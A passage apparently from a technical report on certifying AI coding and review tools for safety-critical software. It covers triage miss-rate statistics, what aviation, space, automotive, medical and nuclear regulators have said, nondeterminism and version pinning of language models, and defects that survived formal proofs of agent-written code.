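
Suppose an analyser produces 2,000 warnings, of which 40 identify real defects, and a triage tool keeps 95% of the real ones and removes 90% of the false alarms. That 95% is higher than the share kept by any tool in the table that left the decision to a language model.

| | Real defects | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to engineers | 38 | 196 | 234 |
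| Hidden | 2 | 1,764 | 1,766 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

At 15 minutes a warning, the work falls from 500 hours to about 59, and 99.9% of the dismissals are correct. But the tool still hides two real defects. If it treats each defect independently, the chance that it keeps all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If it dismissed real defects at the rates in the table for tools that left the decision to a model, it would hide between 5 and 18 of them.

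Checking a random sample of the hidden warnings gives little protection. If engineers read 300 of the 1,766, they have about a 31% chance of finding at least one of the two defects. Even if they find none, that result is consistent with about 16 hidden defects.

If the tool only sorts the warnings and engineers read all 2,000, the tool hides none of them. The engineers can deal with the most likely defects first, but they still spend the 500 hours.

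### The evidence each use would need

| Use | Work removed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI review alongside human review | None | False-alarm rate, and signs that engineers still review as thoroughly |
| AI review in place of an engineer | The human review | Miss rate for each type of defect, compared with engineers on the same code |
| Extra AI-written tests | None | A check of every expected result against the requirement |
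| AI-written tests in place of engineers' tests | Test design | The same check, plus evidence that the tests find realistic faults |
| Sorting warnings that engineers read in full | None | None for credit |
| Hiding warnings | Judging the hidden warnings | A sound argument for each dismissal, or a very low measured dismissal rate for real defects |

A tool's overall miss rate can be misleading, because a project relies on the tool most for defects that other checks miss. Suppose tests would catch 80 of 100 defects, and an AI reviewer finds 75 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. The reviewer misses 20% of all the defects, but 75% of those that the tests would miss.

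Another difficulty with TQL-5, which statistics don't resolve, is finding a requirement that the tool can meet. If the requirement is to report every place where the code departs from its low-level requirements, a reviewer that misses 28% of known bugs fails it. A narrower requirement, such as reporting every signed subtraction stored in 16 bits, is easier to meet, but a conventional analyser can already meet it.

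An additive use can produce evidence for a later subtractive one. The project runs the tool alongside its engineers and logs every defect that they find and the tool misses. The log can't include defects that nobody found, and it may take a long time to build. In the 2,000-warning example, keeping the chance of hiding any real defect to 5% would require a tool that dismisses no more than about 0.13% of real defects. To demonstrate that, the tool would have to assess about 2,300 real defects without dismissing any. At 40 real defects per 2,000 warnings, engineers would have to judge about 117,000 warnings to find that many, which would take about 29,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

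## What regulators and standards bodies have said

A team that wants certification credit for a learned tool has to persuade a certification authority, and authorities have published very little about such tools. They have published much more about AI in general, but most of it is about AI that runs in a flying aircraft or a moving car. Readers can easily misapply those documents to a coding agent.

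### Three uses of AI

A company could replace the rate limiter with a neural network that runs in the flight computer. This is AI inside the product, and any wrong output could move a control surface. The company could instead have a coding agent write the limiter in C. This is AI used to develop the product, which is the use the tool qualification rules concern. The agent doesn't run on the aircraft, and engineers can read and test its code before the code runs in flight. An FAA engineer could also ask a chatbot to summarise the company's certification plan. This is AI used by the regulator's staff, and it doesn't change what the company has to show.

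IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software techniques and recommends against it at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. The entry covers running systems that use AI to correct faults. It is not a general ban on AI and does not apply to using a model to write the code.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied to FAA employees and contractors, and set no rules for the tools of manufacturers applying for certificates. The notice took effect on 23 March 2025 as an interim policy, with a cancellation date one year later. Employees and contractors could use only approved software and had to review all AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness. They could not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision.

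### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) is a plan for developing methods and policy and imposes no requirements on applicants. Most of it concerns AI inside aircraft, but it has a chapter on using AI to improve safety work, including software development.

In that chapter the FAA acknowledges that its existing regulations and guidance were not written with AI in mind, but says they are general enough to apply to it. It warns that AI-generated content can be "inaccurate, misleading, or entirely false". Companies remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A manufacturer therefore couldn't excuse the overflow in the rate limiter by saying that an agent wrote the function. The FAA's position is close to the full-verification view described earlier.

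One principle in the FAA's roadmap is to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a human. The FAA wrote this mainly with pilots in mind, because a pilot who thinks of an autopilot as a colleague may misjudge how it will fail. The roadmap also says that AI is not accountable for anything. If the same principle holds in development, a project can't simply list an AI agent among its staff as a code reviewer. It has to treat the agent as a tool and ask whether that tool needs qualification.

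The FAA is more hopeful about language models than these cautions suggest. It ranks software development, testing and requirements traceability second among its priorities for AI in safety work, after analyzing operational data for signs of danger. It thinks models trained on industry standards might do these jobs with higher assurance than people, who also make mistakes. But it adds that a model may hallucinate or fail to meet some criteria, and concludes only that research is a high priority. It expected research on AI for safety to demonstrate feasibility in three to six years, between 2027 and 2030. In the longer term, it suggests, a single AI system might read all the material on an aircraft and find gaps in the compliance reports, which no single person can do.

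The roadmap is more than two years old, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so it is a poor guide to how the FAA would judge a current agent.

The FAA also says that existing software guidance is not adequate for learned AI inside aircraft. Engineers normally derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the connection. In a neural network, the lowest-level "requirements" are the learned algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can trace those to higher-level requirements. The FAA doesn't apply this argument to tools, but DO-330 requires similar tracing at its higher qualification levels, so a supplier seeking TQL-1 for a language model would face the same problem. The FAA does say it supports applying, and possibly extending, several existing standards to AI, including DO-330.

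### The policy documents the FAA planned

The roadmap's schedule of further documents includes two that the FAA planned to have in draft by the end of 2024. One is a policy statement in which the FAA would tell applicants to disclose any plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and to discuss a certification path with the agency early. The other is a memo titled *Considerations for AI/Machine Learning Used in the Development of Airborne Systems and Equipment*. It is unclear from the FAA's short summary whether the memo would cover coding agents, though the title seems to describe them exactly. As of early December 2026, neither document is known to have been published.

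The FAA also planned to publish position papers in early 2026 on specific uses of AI. It set no date for advisory circulars, which it normally uses to explain acceptable ways to comply with its regulations.

JetZero is using AI agents to help design a blended-wing-body airliner. In *BWB and AI*, a blog post about the project, the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an AI-based aircraft design. JDA expects the FAA to treat the AI's output as ordinary design data that has to meet the existing rules. A consultancy's blog post is weak evidence of what the FAA will do, but this reading agrees with the roadmap.

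Until general guidance appears, the FAA handles new questions project by project. The FAA and the applicant record each question and the agreed criteria in an issue paper. An applicant could propose a learned verification tool this way today. Issue papers are not normally public, so the FAA may already have agreed to terms for such a tool without other companies knowing.

### EASA's position on AI tools

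The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the clearest official statement on AI tools. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. EASA expects a tool to be qualified if safety-related work depends on its output without that verification, and it expects the qualification to be more demanding when the risk is greater.

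This is essentially the rule in DO-178C, but EASA has applied it explicitly to AI tools. EASA must think that somebody could qualify an AI tool, at least in principle, since it did not say that learned tools always need full verification.

EASA's statement leads to the same result as DO-178C for the rate limiter, but it covers more than airborne software. It refers to tools used by "approved organisations", which include maintenance companies, and calls for a separate risk-based test in each domain.

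The paper has no legal force. EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion. The passage on tools is one paragraph long and doesn't explain how to qualify an AI tool or what "independently" means. A project might argue that a second language model had independently verified the first one's code, and the paper doesn't settle whether EASA would agree. Elsewhere, EASA warns that people may trust AI outputs too much and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Those remarks are about people who operate AI systems, but they apply just as well to an engineer approving an agent's code.

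### EASA's proposed rules

EASA's formal rulemaking concerns a different subject: AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their oversight, such as a system that suggests routes to an air traffic controller. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft rule open for comment. EASA says it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

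The proposal isn't in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

EASA's first proposal on AI in aviation does not cover language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will later extend it to other techniques, including hybrid and generative AI. Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, so they are left for later whether they are classed as hybrid or generative.

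The draft may also exclude AI verifiers specifically. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training site, lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in service
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- "AI verification tools without independent human checks"

If that summary is accurate, the last item describes an AI reviewer that replaces an engineer. Leaving such a tool out of the specifications wouldn't prohibit it, but an applicant would have to get it accepted under DO-330 or by agreement with EASA directly. This would be consistent with EASA's September paper, in which the agency expects unverified AI tools to be qualified but doesn't point to the new specifications as the way to do it.

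EASA seems to have planned its work on tools as a separate strand. Waller's slides list three strands for 2024 to 2027: further exploration of AI techniques, the rulemaking, and "trustworthy AI tools". They don't describe the third or give a deadline for it.

The exploration strand has since produced a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper, which was released in June with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The concept papers are technical guidance that EASA uses to prepare for later rules. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. EASA's announcement doesn't mention development tools, but Charrier listed the draft as work in progress in his June talk on AI tooling.

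At its AI conference in September, EASA also displayed ten AI systems chosen from 50 submissions, and attendees voted for the winners. One finalist, Xcert AI, helps engineers work through certification requirements, according to AVweb. Being a finalist shows that EASA is interested in such tools, but it is not approval.

### The aviation industry's machine-learning standard

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have a joint committee on AI. In 2021 it published a statement of concerns about AI in safety-related aviation systems. Charrier reported in June 2026 that the committee planned to publish its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, by the end of the year.

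The standard concerns machine learning inside aviation systems. In its roadmap, the FAA describes it as an industry standard for assuring the safety of learned AI, meaning AI that no longer changes once it is in service. The standard would therefore not replace DO-330 or give a coding agent a qualification level. A supplier might still use parts of it, because a fixed language model is also a learned system, and a recognised method for documenting training data or testing a network could fill part of the gap in DO-330. The supplier would have to persuade the authority that the method suited a tool.

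### NASA's cautions

NASA's software engineering handbook, in the topic *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The handbook is guidance, and NASA's binding software requirements are in NPR 7150.2.

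It is not obvious whether that recommendation covers a coding agent. The topic is mostly about AI that NASA embeds in its software and uses in making decisions, but its scope includes agents that plan and act using tools. The hazards it lists for the safety case include hallucinations and unsafe tool use, which a coding agent can also produce. However, if the agent's output is ordinary C code that engineers verify in full, the AI isn't part of the safety-critical application. A project manager could then fairly say that the recommendation doesn't apply, though a cautious one might ask for a safety case anyway.

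NPR 7150.2 is clearer about generated code, although NASA wrote the relevant requirement for conventional generators. A project that generates source code automatically must define how it will verify the generator, set limits on its use, and keep it under configuration control. It must also verify the generated code by the same standards and processes as handwritten code. NASA links its AI guidance to this requirement, which supports full verification of the output and goes a little further by requiring the project to examine the tool too.

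NASA also encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects, security problems and gaps in test coverage, but staff must validate both how they use the tool and what it reports. This guidance permits the additive uses described earlier. A triage tool that hides warnings would be harder to reconcile with the guidance, because someone would also have to validate the warnings it dismissed.

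NASA says that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles, and that projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. It notes that ordinary code coverage doesn't work for neural networks. It also wants projects to measure whether human oversight is effective, for example by recording how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task. Few of the other official statements ask for anything so specific. A project could collect the same figures for its code reviewers. If an engineer approved 200 AI-written functions in a row at two minutes each, the review record alone would not be very convincing evidence that the review was effective.

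### Cars, industry and railways

ISO and IEC have come closer than the aviation bodies to treating AI tools as a separate topic. In January 2024 they published TR 5469, a joint technical report on functional safety and AI. Its scope includes AI used to design and develop safety-related functions, and AI used within them.

TR 5469 sorts AI by how a project uses it and by how well engineers can assess the technology. In its scheme for uses, level A is AI inside the safety-related system and level B is AI used only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Levels C and D cover AI outside the safety function, with D reserved for AI that cannot affect it. The scheme for technologies has three classes:

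- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the necessary confidence.
- **Class III:** engineers can't identify such methods.

Under TR 5469, a coding agent for the rate limiter would be at level B, but its class is debatable. Supporters of qualifying a fixed model would put it in class II, citing the kinds of testing described earlier. Ladkin's report on deep neural networks and IEC 61508 is evidence against class I, but it doesn't settle whether the agent belongs in class II or class III. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a project can't comply with it or claim credit under it.

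The next document in this line of work, the draft ISO 22440, may be more useful. Charrier lists it as having an appendix on the classification and qualification of AI tools, and it is the only known standards project with a part devoted to that question. The draft could still change, and an appendix to a general document wouldn't by itself alter the tool clauses of ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. But assessors currently have no reference on the question and could use the appendix as one.

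Any such appendix will have to address basic questions such as how the AI was trained and whether anybody can explain how it reached its answer. ELISA, a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-related products, raises these questions in *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026). ELISA is not a standards body, but engineers are bringing the same questions to standards bodies.

For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the standard for tools, and its clause on tools has no special rules for AI. ISO is preparing a new edition. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for AI-based software tools. MISRA holds AI-written code to its ordinary coding rules, which leaves open whether the model could ever be given credit.

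Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716, which replaced two older standards in 2023 and uses the same three tool classes as IEC 61508. A language model whose code ends up in a signalling system would be in T3, the most demanding class, because a tool's class depends on what its output can affect. Here too, the existing rules can easily classify a learned tool, but producing the evidence that the class requires is hard.

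### Medical devices and nuclear plants

US rules require medical device manufacturers to validate software used in production or in their quality systems for its intended use. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on how to do this, using an approach called computer software assurance. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider what would happen if the software failed and test more rigorously where a failure could endanger patients. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover software that is itself a medical device or part of one.

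For a company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, the guidance covers an AI system that inspects finished pumps on the production line, but not the code inside the pump. Even if an AI agent wrote that code, the manufacturer has to verify it under the rules for device software. An AI tool that reviews the code is harder to classify. The company could argue that the tool automates part of the quality system, in which case it would have to validate the tool for that use. This validation is more flexible than aviation qualification, with no levels and no fixed list of objectives.

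The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, has no qualification levels for tools. For higher-risk software, it requires manufacturers to include tools in their planning and to control the versions of any that could affect the product. Its 2006 text and 2015 amendment predate modern language models.

The nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada published a joint paper in September 2024 on considerations for developing AI systems for nuclear applications. It creates no new requirements. It mainly covers AI that operators would deploy, such as equipment-monitoring systems, so it offers little help to a company that wants credit for an AI tool that checks reactor protection software. That company would have to rely on the existing nuclear software standards and its own discussions with the regulator.

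### What current rules permit

None of these bodies prohibits AI-written code in safety-critical products, and none offers an easier route for it. They agree that the company, not the AI or its supplier, has to show that the product is safe. Beyond that, the four positions in this debate have quite different bases.

| Position | Under current rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verify everything the AI writes | Permitted | Any guidance on whether AI-written code needs different checks |
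| Qualify only the checker | Permitted, through the ordinary tool and formal methods rules | Nothing specific to AI |
| Qualify a fixed model | Not prohibited; the authority decides case by case | An agreed method and a standard of evidence |
| Give an AI verifier limited credit | Possible in principle at TQL-5; the authority has to agree | An acceptable miss rate, and a ruling on independence |

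The top two rows need no new policy, which is probably why companies and toolmakers favour them. For the bottom two, an applicant has to negotiate with the authority without a published precedent. The authority would be entitled to refuse, and its refusal wouldn't bind other authorities or decide the outcome for other projects.

The more binding a document is, the less directly it addresses AI tools. The documents that projects must satisfy, such as DO-178C where an authority has accepted it for a project, don't mention language models. EASA's proposed specifications could become binding, but they leave language models for later. The clearest sentence on AI tools is in a conference paper that nobody has to follow, so an applicant can quote it to EASA but can't require EASA to act on it.

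No authority is known to have said how many successful trials a learned tool would need, whether the supplier must disclose its training data, or what happens to the tool's credit when the supplier changes the model. The FAA does say that each new version of a learned system inside an aircraft must go through safety assurance, and it would probably ask for at least as much from a tool whose output nobody checks.

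The authorities have also not said how precisely a project must disclose its use of AI. In its planned policy statement, the FAA would ask applicants to disclose it early, but a line in a certification plan that engineers "may use AI assistance" could cover anything from autocompletion to an agent that writes every function. An applicant would do better to describe each use separately, including the model, the task, the objective affected and who verifies the result. If the authority objects to an AI reviewer, the project can then assign an engineer to the review instead before the code exists, when the change is still easy to make.

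## Nondeterministic output, silent updates and fixed versions

When a project qualifies a tool, it shows how one version behaves and then relies on that version. This is difficult with language models because the same model can produce different output for the same request, and a provider can change or withdraw a model while a project is still using it. Engineers can now remove most of the variation between runs if they run the model themselves, although people often cite that variation as the reason a language model can never be qualified. A harder problem is that a model with consistent output can still produce something different when somebody rewords the requirement.

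### The determinism rule

DO-178B let projects qualify only deterministic tools, meaning those that give "the same output for the same input data when operating in the same environment". An FAA research report on development tools, which drew on industry surveys from 2002 to 2004, recorded that companies didn't know how to demonstrate determinism. One vendor argued that more than 6,000 past design models had tested it implicitly. The researchers concluded that the requirement did not seem realistically testable.

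The same report quotes FAA Order 8110.49, which softened the rule by counting a tool as deterministic if the applicant can show that every possible variation in its output for a given input is correct. The order's example is a diagram tool whose output depends partly on the sequence of entries in an internal table, which the user can't control. But the FAA kept the strict reading for any tool that affects the final executable image, the compiled program that goes into the aircraft.

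The softer reading could apply to a model that reviews code. The model may word its comment on the rate limiter's overflow differently each time, as long as it always reports the overflow. If it misses the overflow in one run out of ten, it fails, because that run's output is wrong. A model that writes the code affects the executable, so the strict reading would apply even if the model only alternated between two versions of the function that behave identically.

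DO-178C replaced the section that contained the rule. The FAA's guide to the changes describes a new section on when a tool needs qualification and at what level, with the objectives moved to DO-330. The guide's entries for that section don't mention determinism. Applicants still have reason to expect authorities to care about it, because DO-330 creates much of the same pressure. The user has to test the tool against its operational requirements, and a passed test means little if the next run could give a different result.

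*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that repeating a test can't confirm the behaviour of any AI system that picks its output at random. It also quotes an earlier aviation study, which called the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can turn off the random choice, but the statistical link comes from training and remains even when the output never varies.

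### Where the variation comes from

A language model usually picks each token, or piece of its answer, at random, with probabilities based on a score for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter, because each probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). When choosing between two tokens that score 2.0 and 1.9, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time at temperature 1 and about 73% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

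The scores themselves can change slightly because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 10.0 and four values of 0.04. If it starts from 10.0, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the small values first, it gets 0.16 and then 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If a rival token scores 10.1, the order determines which token the model writes, and every later token depends on that choice. Real processors keep more digits, but a model's scores depend on sums of thousands of terms.

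The order of addition changes mainly because a server batches a user's request with other people's requests that arrive at the same time, and the batch size varies with load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that names this varying load as the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that splitting a model across a different number of processors can also change the output.

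Many large models also contain a router, which sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, which makes the difference much larger. If the server limits how many tokens each expert handles at once, other users' requests can affect the routing too.

A coding agent adds further variation. Its next prompt includes whatever it has just read, such as compiler messages or search results, so one different token can lead it to open a different file. Its tools may also return different results for the same input. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that rebuilding a common type of search index from identical data changed the results for 3 of 33 queries. Longer tasks are less likely to repeat exactly. If each of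 50 model calls has a 99% chance of repeating exactly, the whole task will do so only about 60% of the time.

### Hosted models at temperature zero

Suzuki sent identical requests to 14 hosted deployments, reaching each of seven models by two routes. In a task that resembles an AI verifier's job, each model read public documents about a blood glucose meter, judged whether they satisfied a stated requirement, and quoted its evidence. Every deployment received 70 prompts, five times a day on two days.

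None of the 14 was fully repeatable, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. When asked about a requirement on the number of meters and measurements in a study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times in five runs on the same day.

Requesting temperature 0 did not eliminate the variation. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and four of Google's accepted it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Through Anthropic's own service, its verdict changed within a day on 4 of the 70 prompts, and some part of its output changed on 31. Through Amazon's service, with the same version and settings, no verdicts changed and the output varied on only 2 prompts. Recording only a model's name therefore does not identify what a project tested.

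The quoted evidence varied more than the verdicts. Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic, changed its verdict on 11 prompts in a day and its cited passages on 23 prompts. An engineer checking such a tool's output may therefore judge it differently depending on which passages it cited that day.

Five identical answers are also weak evidence of stability. A model with a 45% chance of departing from its usual answer on each run would still give that answer five times in a row about 5% of the time.

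Average performance can hold steady while individual results vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same test-writing task, and its success rate stayed close to 96%. Yet for 10 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid tests changed between runs. A steady average is not enough for a safety project, which needs the right tests for each requirement.

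### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment that popularised this solution, a thousand identical requests produced 80 different answers with ordinary software and a single answer with the batch-invariant version (summarised in Zhu, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

Suzuki measured the slowdown from batch invariance on Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, by sending it requests from eight senders at once. Without batch invariance, the model's output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and its verdict on 5. When batch invariance was turned on, none of the 350 outputs varied, and the run took 18% longer. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside it has reproduced the results. Even if the slowdown were several times larger, the added expense would be trivial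 compared with the cost of reviewing Level A code by hand. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to reduce the slowdown by enforcing determinism only for the requests that need it.

Batch invariance doesn't work with every model or remove every source of variation. One of the models Suzuki tried could not run in that mode. Results also depended on a server setting that controls how much prompt text the software processes in one step. When Suzuki lowered it, more than 110 of 776 outputs changed if he processed eight items at once, but none changed if he processed one at a time. Moving the system to a different type of graphics processor (GPU) changed 34 of 776 verdicts. A second machine with the new type of GPU reproduced the first one's results exactly, so output was repeatable on either type but differed between them.

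### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Determinism does not make a model's answers correct more often, since a model that writes the faulty 16-bit subtraction every time is also deterministic. It does let engineers reproduce that fault while they investigate it. It also lets them rerun old tests after a change and know that the change caused any difference.

Determinism can even remove the safeguard of repeating a review. Suppose an AI reviewer notices the overflow in 70% of its runs. If the runs are independent, at least one of three will catch it about 97% of the time. A deterministic reviewer that misses the overflow once will miss it every time the project repeats the review.

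For qualification, how a model responds to rewording that preserves the meaning matters more than whether it is deterministic. One engineer might write that "the output shall not move by more than *d* in one step", and another that "each step shall change the output by at most *d*". A person would treat these as the same requirement. A deterministic model could still compute the difference between successive outputs in 32 bits for one sentence and 16 bits for the other, every time. The definition of a conventional generator's input language settles which differences in the input can affect the code, but English has no such definition.

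Two studies described earlier give some idea of how strongly a prompt can affect results for code. In one, short instructions about coding rules greatly reduced violations. In the other, a false note that a check was present made models miss more real vulnerabilities. Both studies changed the prompt's content as well as its wording, so they don't isolate the effect of rewording. A project's prompts will differ in both content and wording.

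A team can measure the effect of rewording on its own task by writing each requirement in several ways, generating a function from each version and running the functions on the same inputs, including extreme values. If the requirement allows only one correct output and the functions disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because the functions may share a mistake. A form with fixed fields, like the one in the limiter example, leaves less text to reword, but the team still has to test the form's free-text sentence this way.

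### Models that change or disappear

In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs within a day, through both of Google's services. Overnight, its verdict changed on one prompt through one service and on two through the other, although its identifier stayed the same. A single day of testing would have missed this. The chance that two of its full outputs differed was 1% to 9% within a day and 18% to 52% across the two days. The provider may have changed the model, the software or the hardware, and a customer can't tell which.

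Suzuki cites other reports of a model's behaviour changing while its name stayed the same. Providers describe their "seed" setting, which is meant to make random choices repeatable, as only "best effort", and they retire hosted versions on a few months' notice.

A project could watch for silent changes by sending the same 100 requests every morning. If the model's output is repeatable, any difference is a warning, and an update that changed 2% of its answers would change at least one of the 100 about 87% of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions research that uses such comparisons to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise model. But the full output of eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments varied on all 70 prompts within one day. With a model like that, the project would have to compare error rates over many requests, and might use a changed model for weeks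 before noticing.

### What to freeze

Version pinning means fixing everything that could change the tool's output, which includes much more than the model. The table adapts Suzuki's list to a coding agent. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precedes every request.

| What to record | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider's version name | The files and a checksum |
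| System prompt, templates and sampling settings | Those the project supplies and the provider accepts | All of them |
| Inference software | Hidden from the customer | Version, batch mode, processing-step size and limit on simultaneous requests |
| Hardware | Hidden from the customer | GPU model, number of GPUs and driver version |
| Agent software, compiler, analysers and search index | Exact versions, if the project runs them | Exact versions |
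| Project files and limit on attempts | A snapshot and the limit | A snapshot and the limit |

A provider could offer a frozen copy of a hosted model and disclose how it runs. Without this, a project that needs a fixed configuration has to run a downloadable model itself.

Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, drivers and packaged software with the project's records. EU rules require medical device manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, but the same GPU model may not be available for that long. On new hardware, the project would have to rerun its reference cases and list what had changed.

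A fixed version of a model keeps its faults. According to Pothon, DO-330 requires an analysis of a tool's known problems at every qualification level, and he expects this to be difficult without data from the vendor. A compiler vendor can publish a list of specific bugs, but nobody could write a complete list for a language model, because there is no limit to the prompts that could cause errors.

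### Requalifying after an update

At the rate quoted earlier for Level A software, 3 to 12 lines per developer per day, a team of 20 would need between 208 and 833 working days, or roughly one to four years, to produce 50,000 lines. The two Claude Opus versions in the code-review benchmark described earlier came out about five months apart. At that pace, between two and nine new versions would appear during the project. The manufacturer may still be modifying the software long after certification.

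DO-330 treats a change to the tool's environment more leniently than a change to the tool. Pothon says that if only the environment changes, as when a company upgrades its workstations, the user can assess the effect without involving the tool's developer. A new GPU can change a language model's results, as the 34 changed verdicts in Suzuki's test show, so the user would have to repeat the tests even if the GPU counts as part of the environment.

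If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis identifies what needs verifying again. When one translation rule changes in a conventional generator, engineers can concentrate on the tests that use that rule. Retraining a language model produces a different model, so engineers have no sound basis for skipping any of the tests. In the earlier example, judging the results again could take another 18 person-years.

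Repeatable output can reduce this work. If the new version gives exactly the same answer to a test as the old one did, the old judgement still holds, and engineers need to examine only the answers that changed. But after Suzuki changed the GPU and kept the model's weights the same, only 117 of 776 answers were identical character for character. For generated code, automatic tests could compare how the old and new functions behave and show engineers which differences are likely to matter.

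The cost of requalification gives a project a reason to keep an old model, which can reduce safety if the tool is a reviewer. In the code-review benchmark, the newer Claude Opus version found about 50% more of the known bugs than the older one. A project could have both stability and performance by claiming credit only for the pinned model and running the newest one alongside it. The newest model would only add findings, so the project could replace it at any time.

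A project that runs its own model can prevent random sampling, other users' traffic and silent updates from changing its results, at a small cost compared with verification. These controls don't show that the model's answers are correct or will stay the same when an engineer rewords a requirement. The project still needs test evidence for the fixed model, or a checker strong enough that the model's variation no longer matters.

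## What gets past a formal proof of AI-written code

A sound checker guarantees only the properties it checks. In 2026 several teams had agents write software and prove it correct, then looked for remaining defects. Hardly any came from a mistake in a proof, and most were in something nobody had used the prover to check.

### A collection of proved security software

Philipp, who wants to use the prover to judge AI-written code, tried this at secunet, a German security company. In July 2026 he reported on a collection of security software in Ada and SPARK, including encryption routines, several network protocols and a secure messaging client. AI agents (first GPT-5.5, later Claude Opus 4.8) wrote the code, contracts, tests and proofs. A supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

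GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations for about 77,700 lines of code. Roughly a tenth of the obligations belong to a human-written data structure. The total also combines proofs of two different guarantees. Absence of run-time errors means that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses an uninitialised variable. Functional correctness means that the code computes what its specification requires. A rate limiter that let every request through would be free of run-time errors but functionally incorrect.

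| Agent-written software | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test vectors |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parsing code; no run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests |
| Five post-quantum schemes | No run-time errors | Official test vectors |
| IKEv2, TLS and SSH network protocols | No run-time errors | Exchanges with independently written programs |

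The functional proofs cover the parts whose mathematics was simple enough to model. None of the protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or that it is secure.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent takes 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand, based on a single comparison that he calls illustrative. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write the post-quantum scheme FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a ratio of 40. The lower figure allows for review and time spent building the agent's instructions. The comparison doesn't show how long proving functional correctness would have taken. FrodoKEM is also one of the modules in which a defect remained after the proof.

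### Two defects that survived

FrodoKEM encodes a message as a list of numbers, packing a few bits into each. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets. Packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause an overflow or a stray memory access, so all the proof obligations were true and GNATprove proved them. The encoder also passed the official test vectors for the smallest set, but the vectors for the larger sets exposed the defect.

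A contract that gave the right number of bits for each parameter set would have caught this. But the agents also wrote the contracts, and an agent that had misread the standard could have put the same two bits in the contract.

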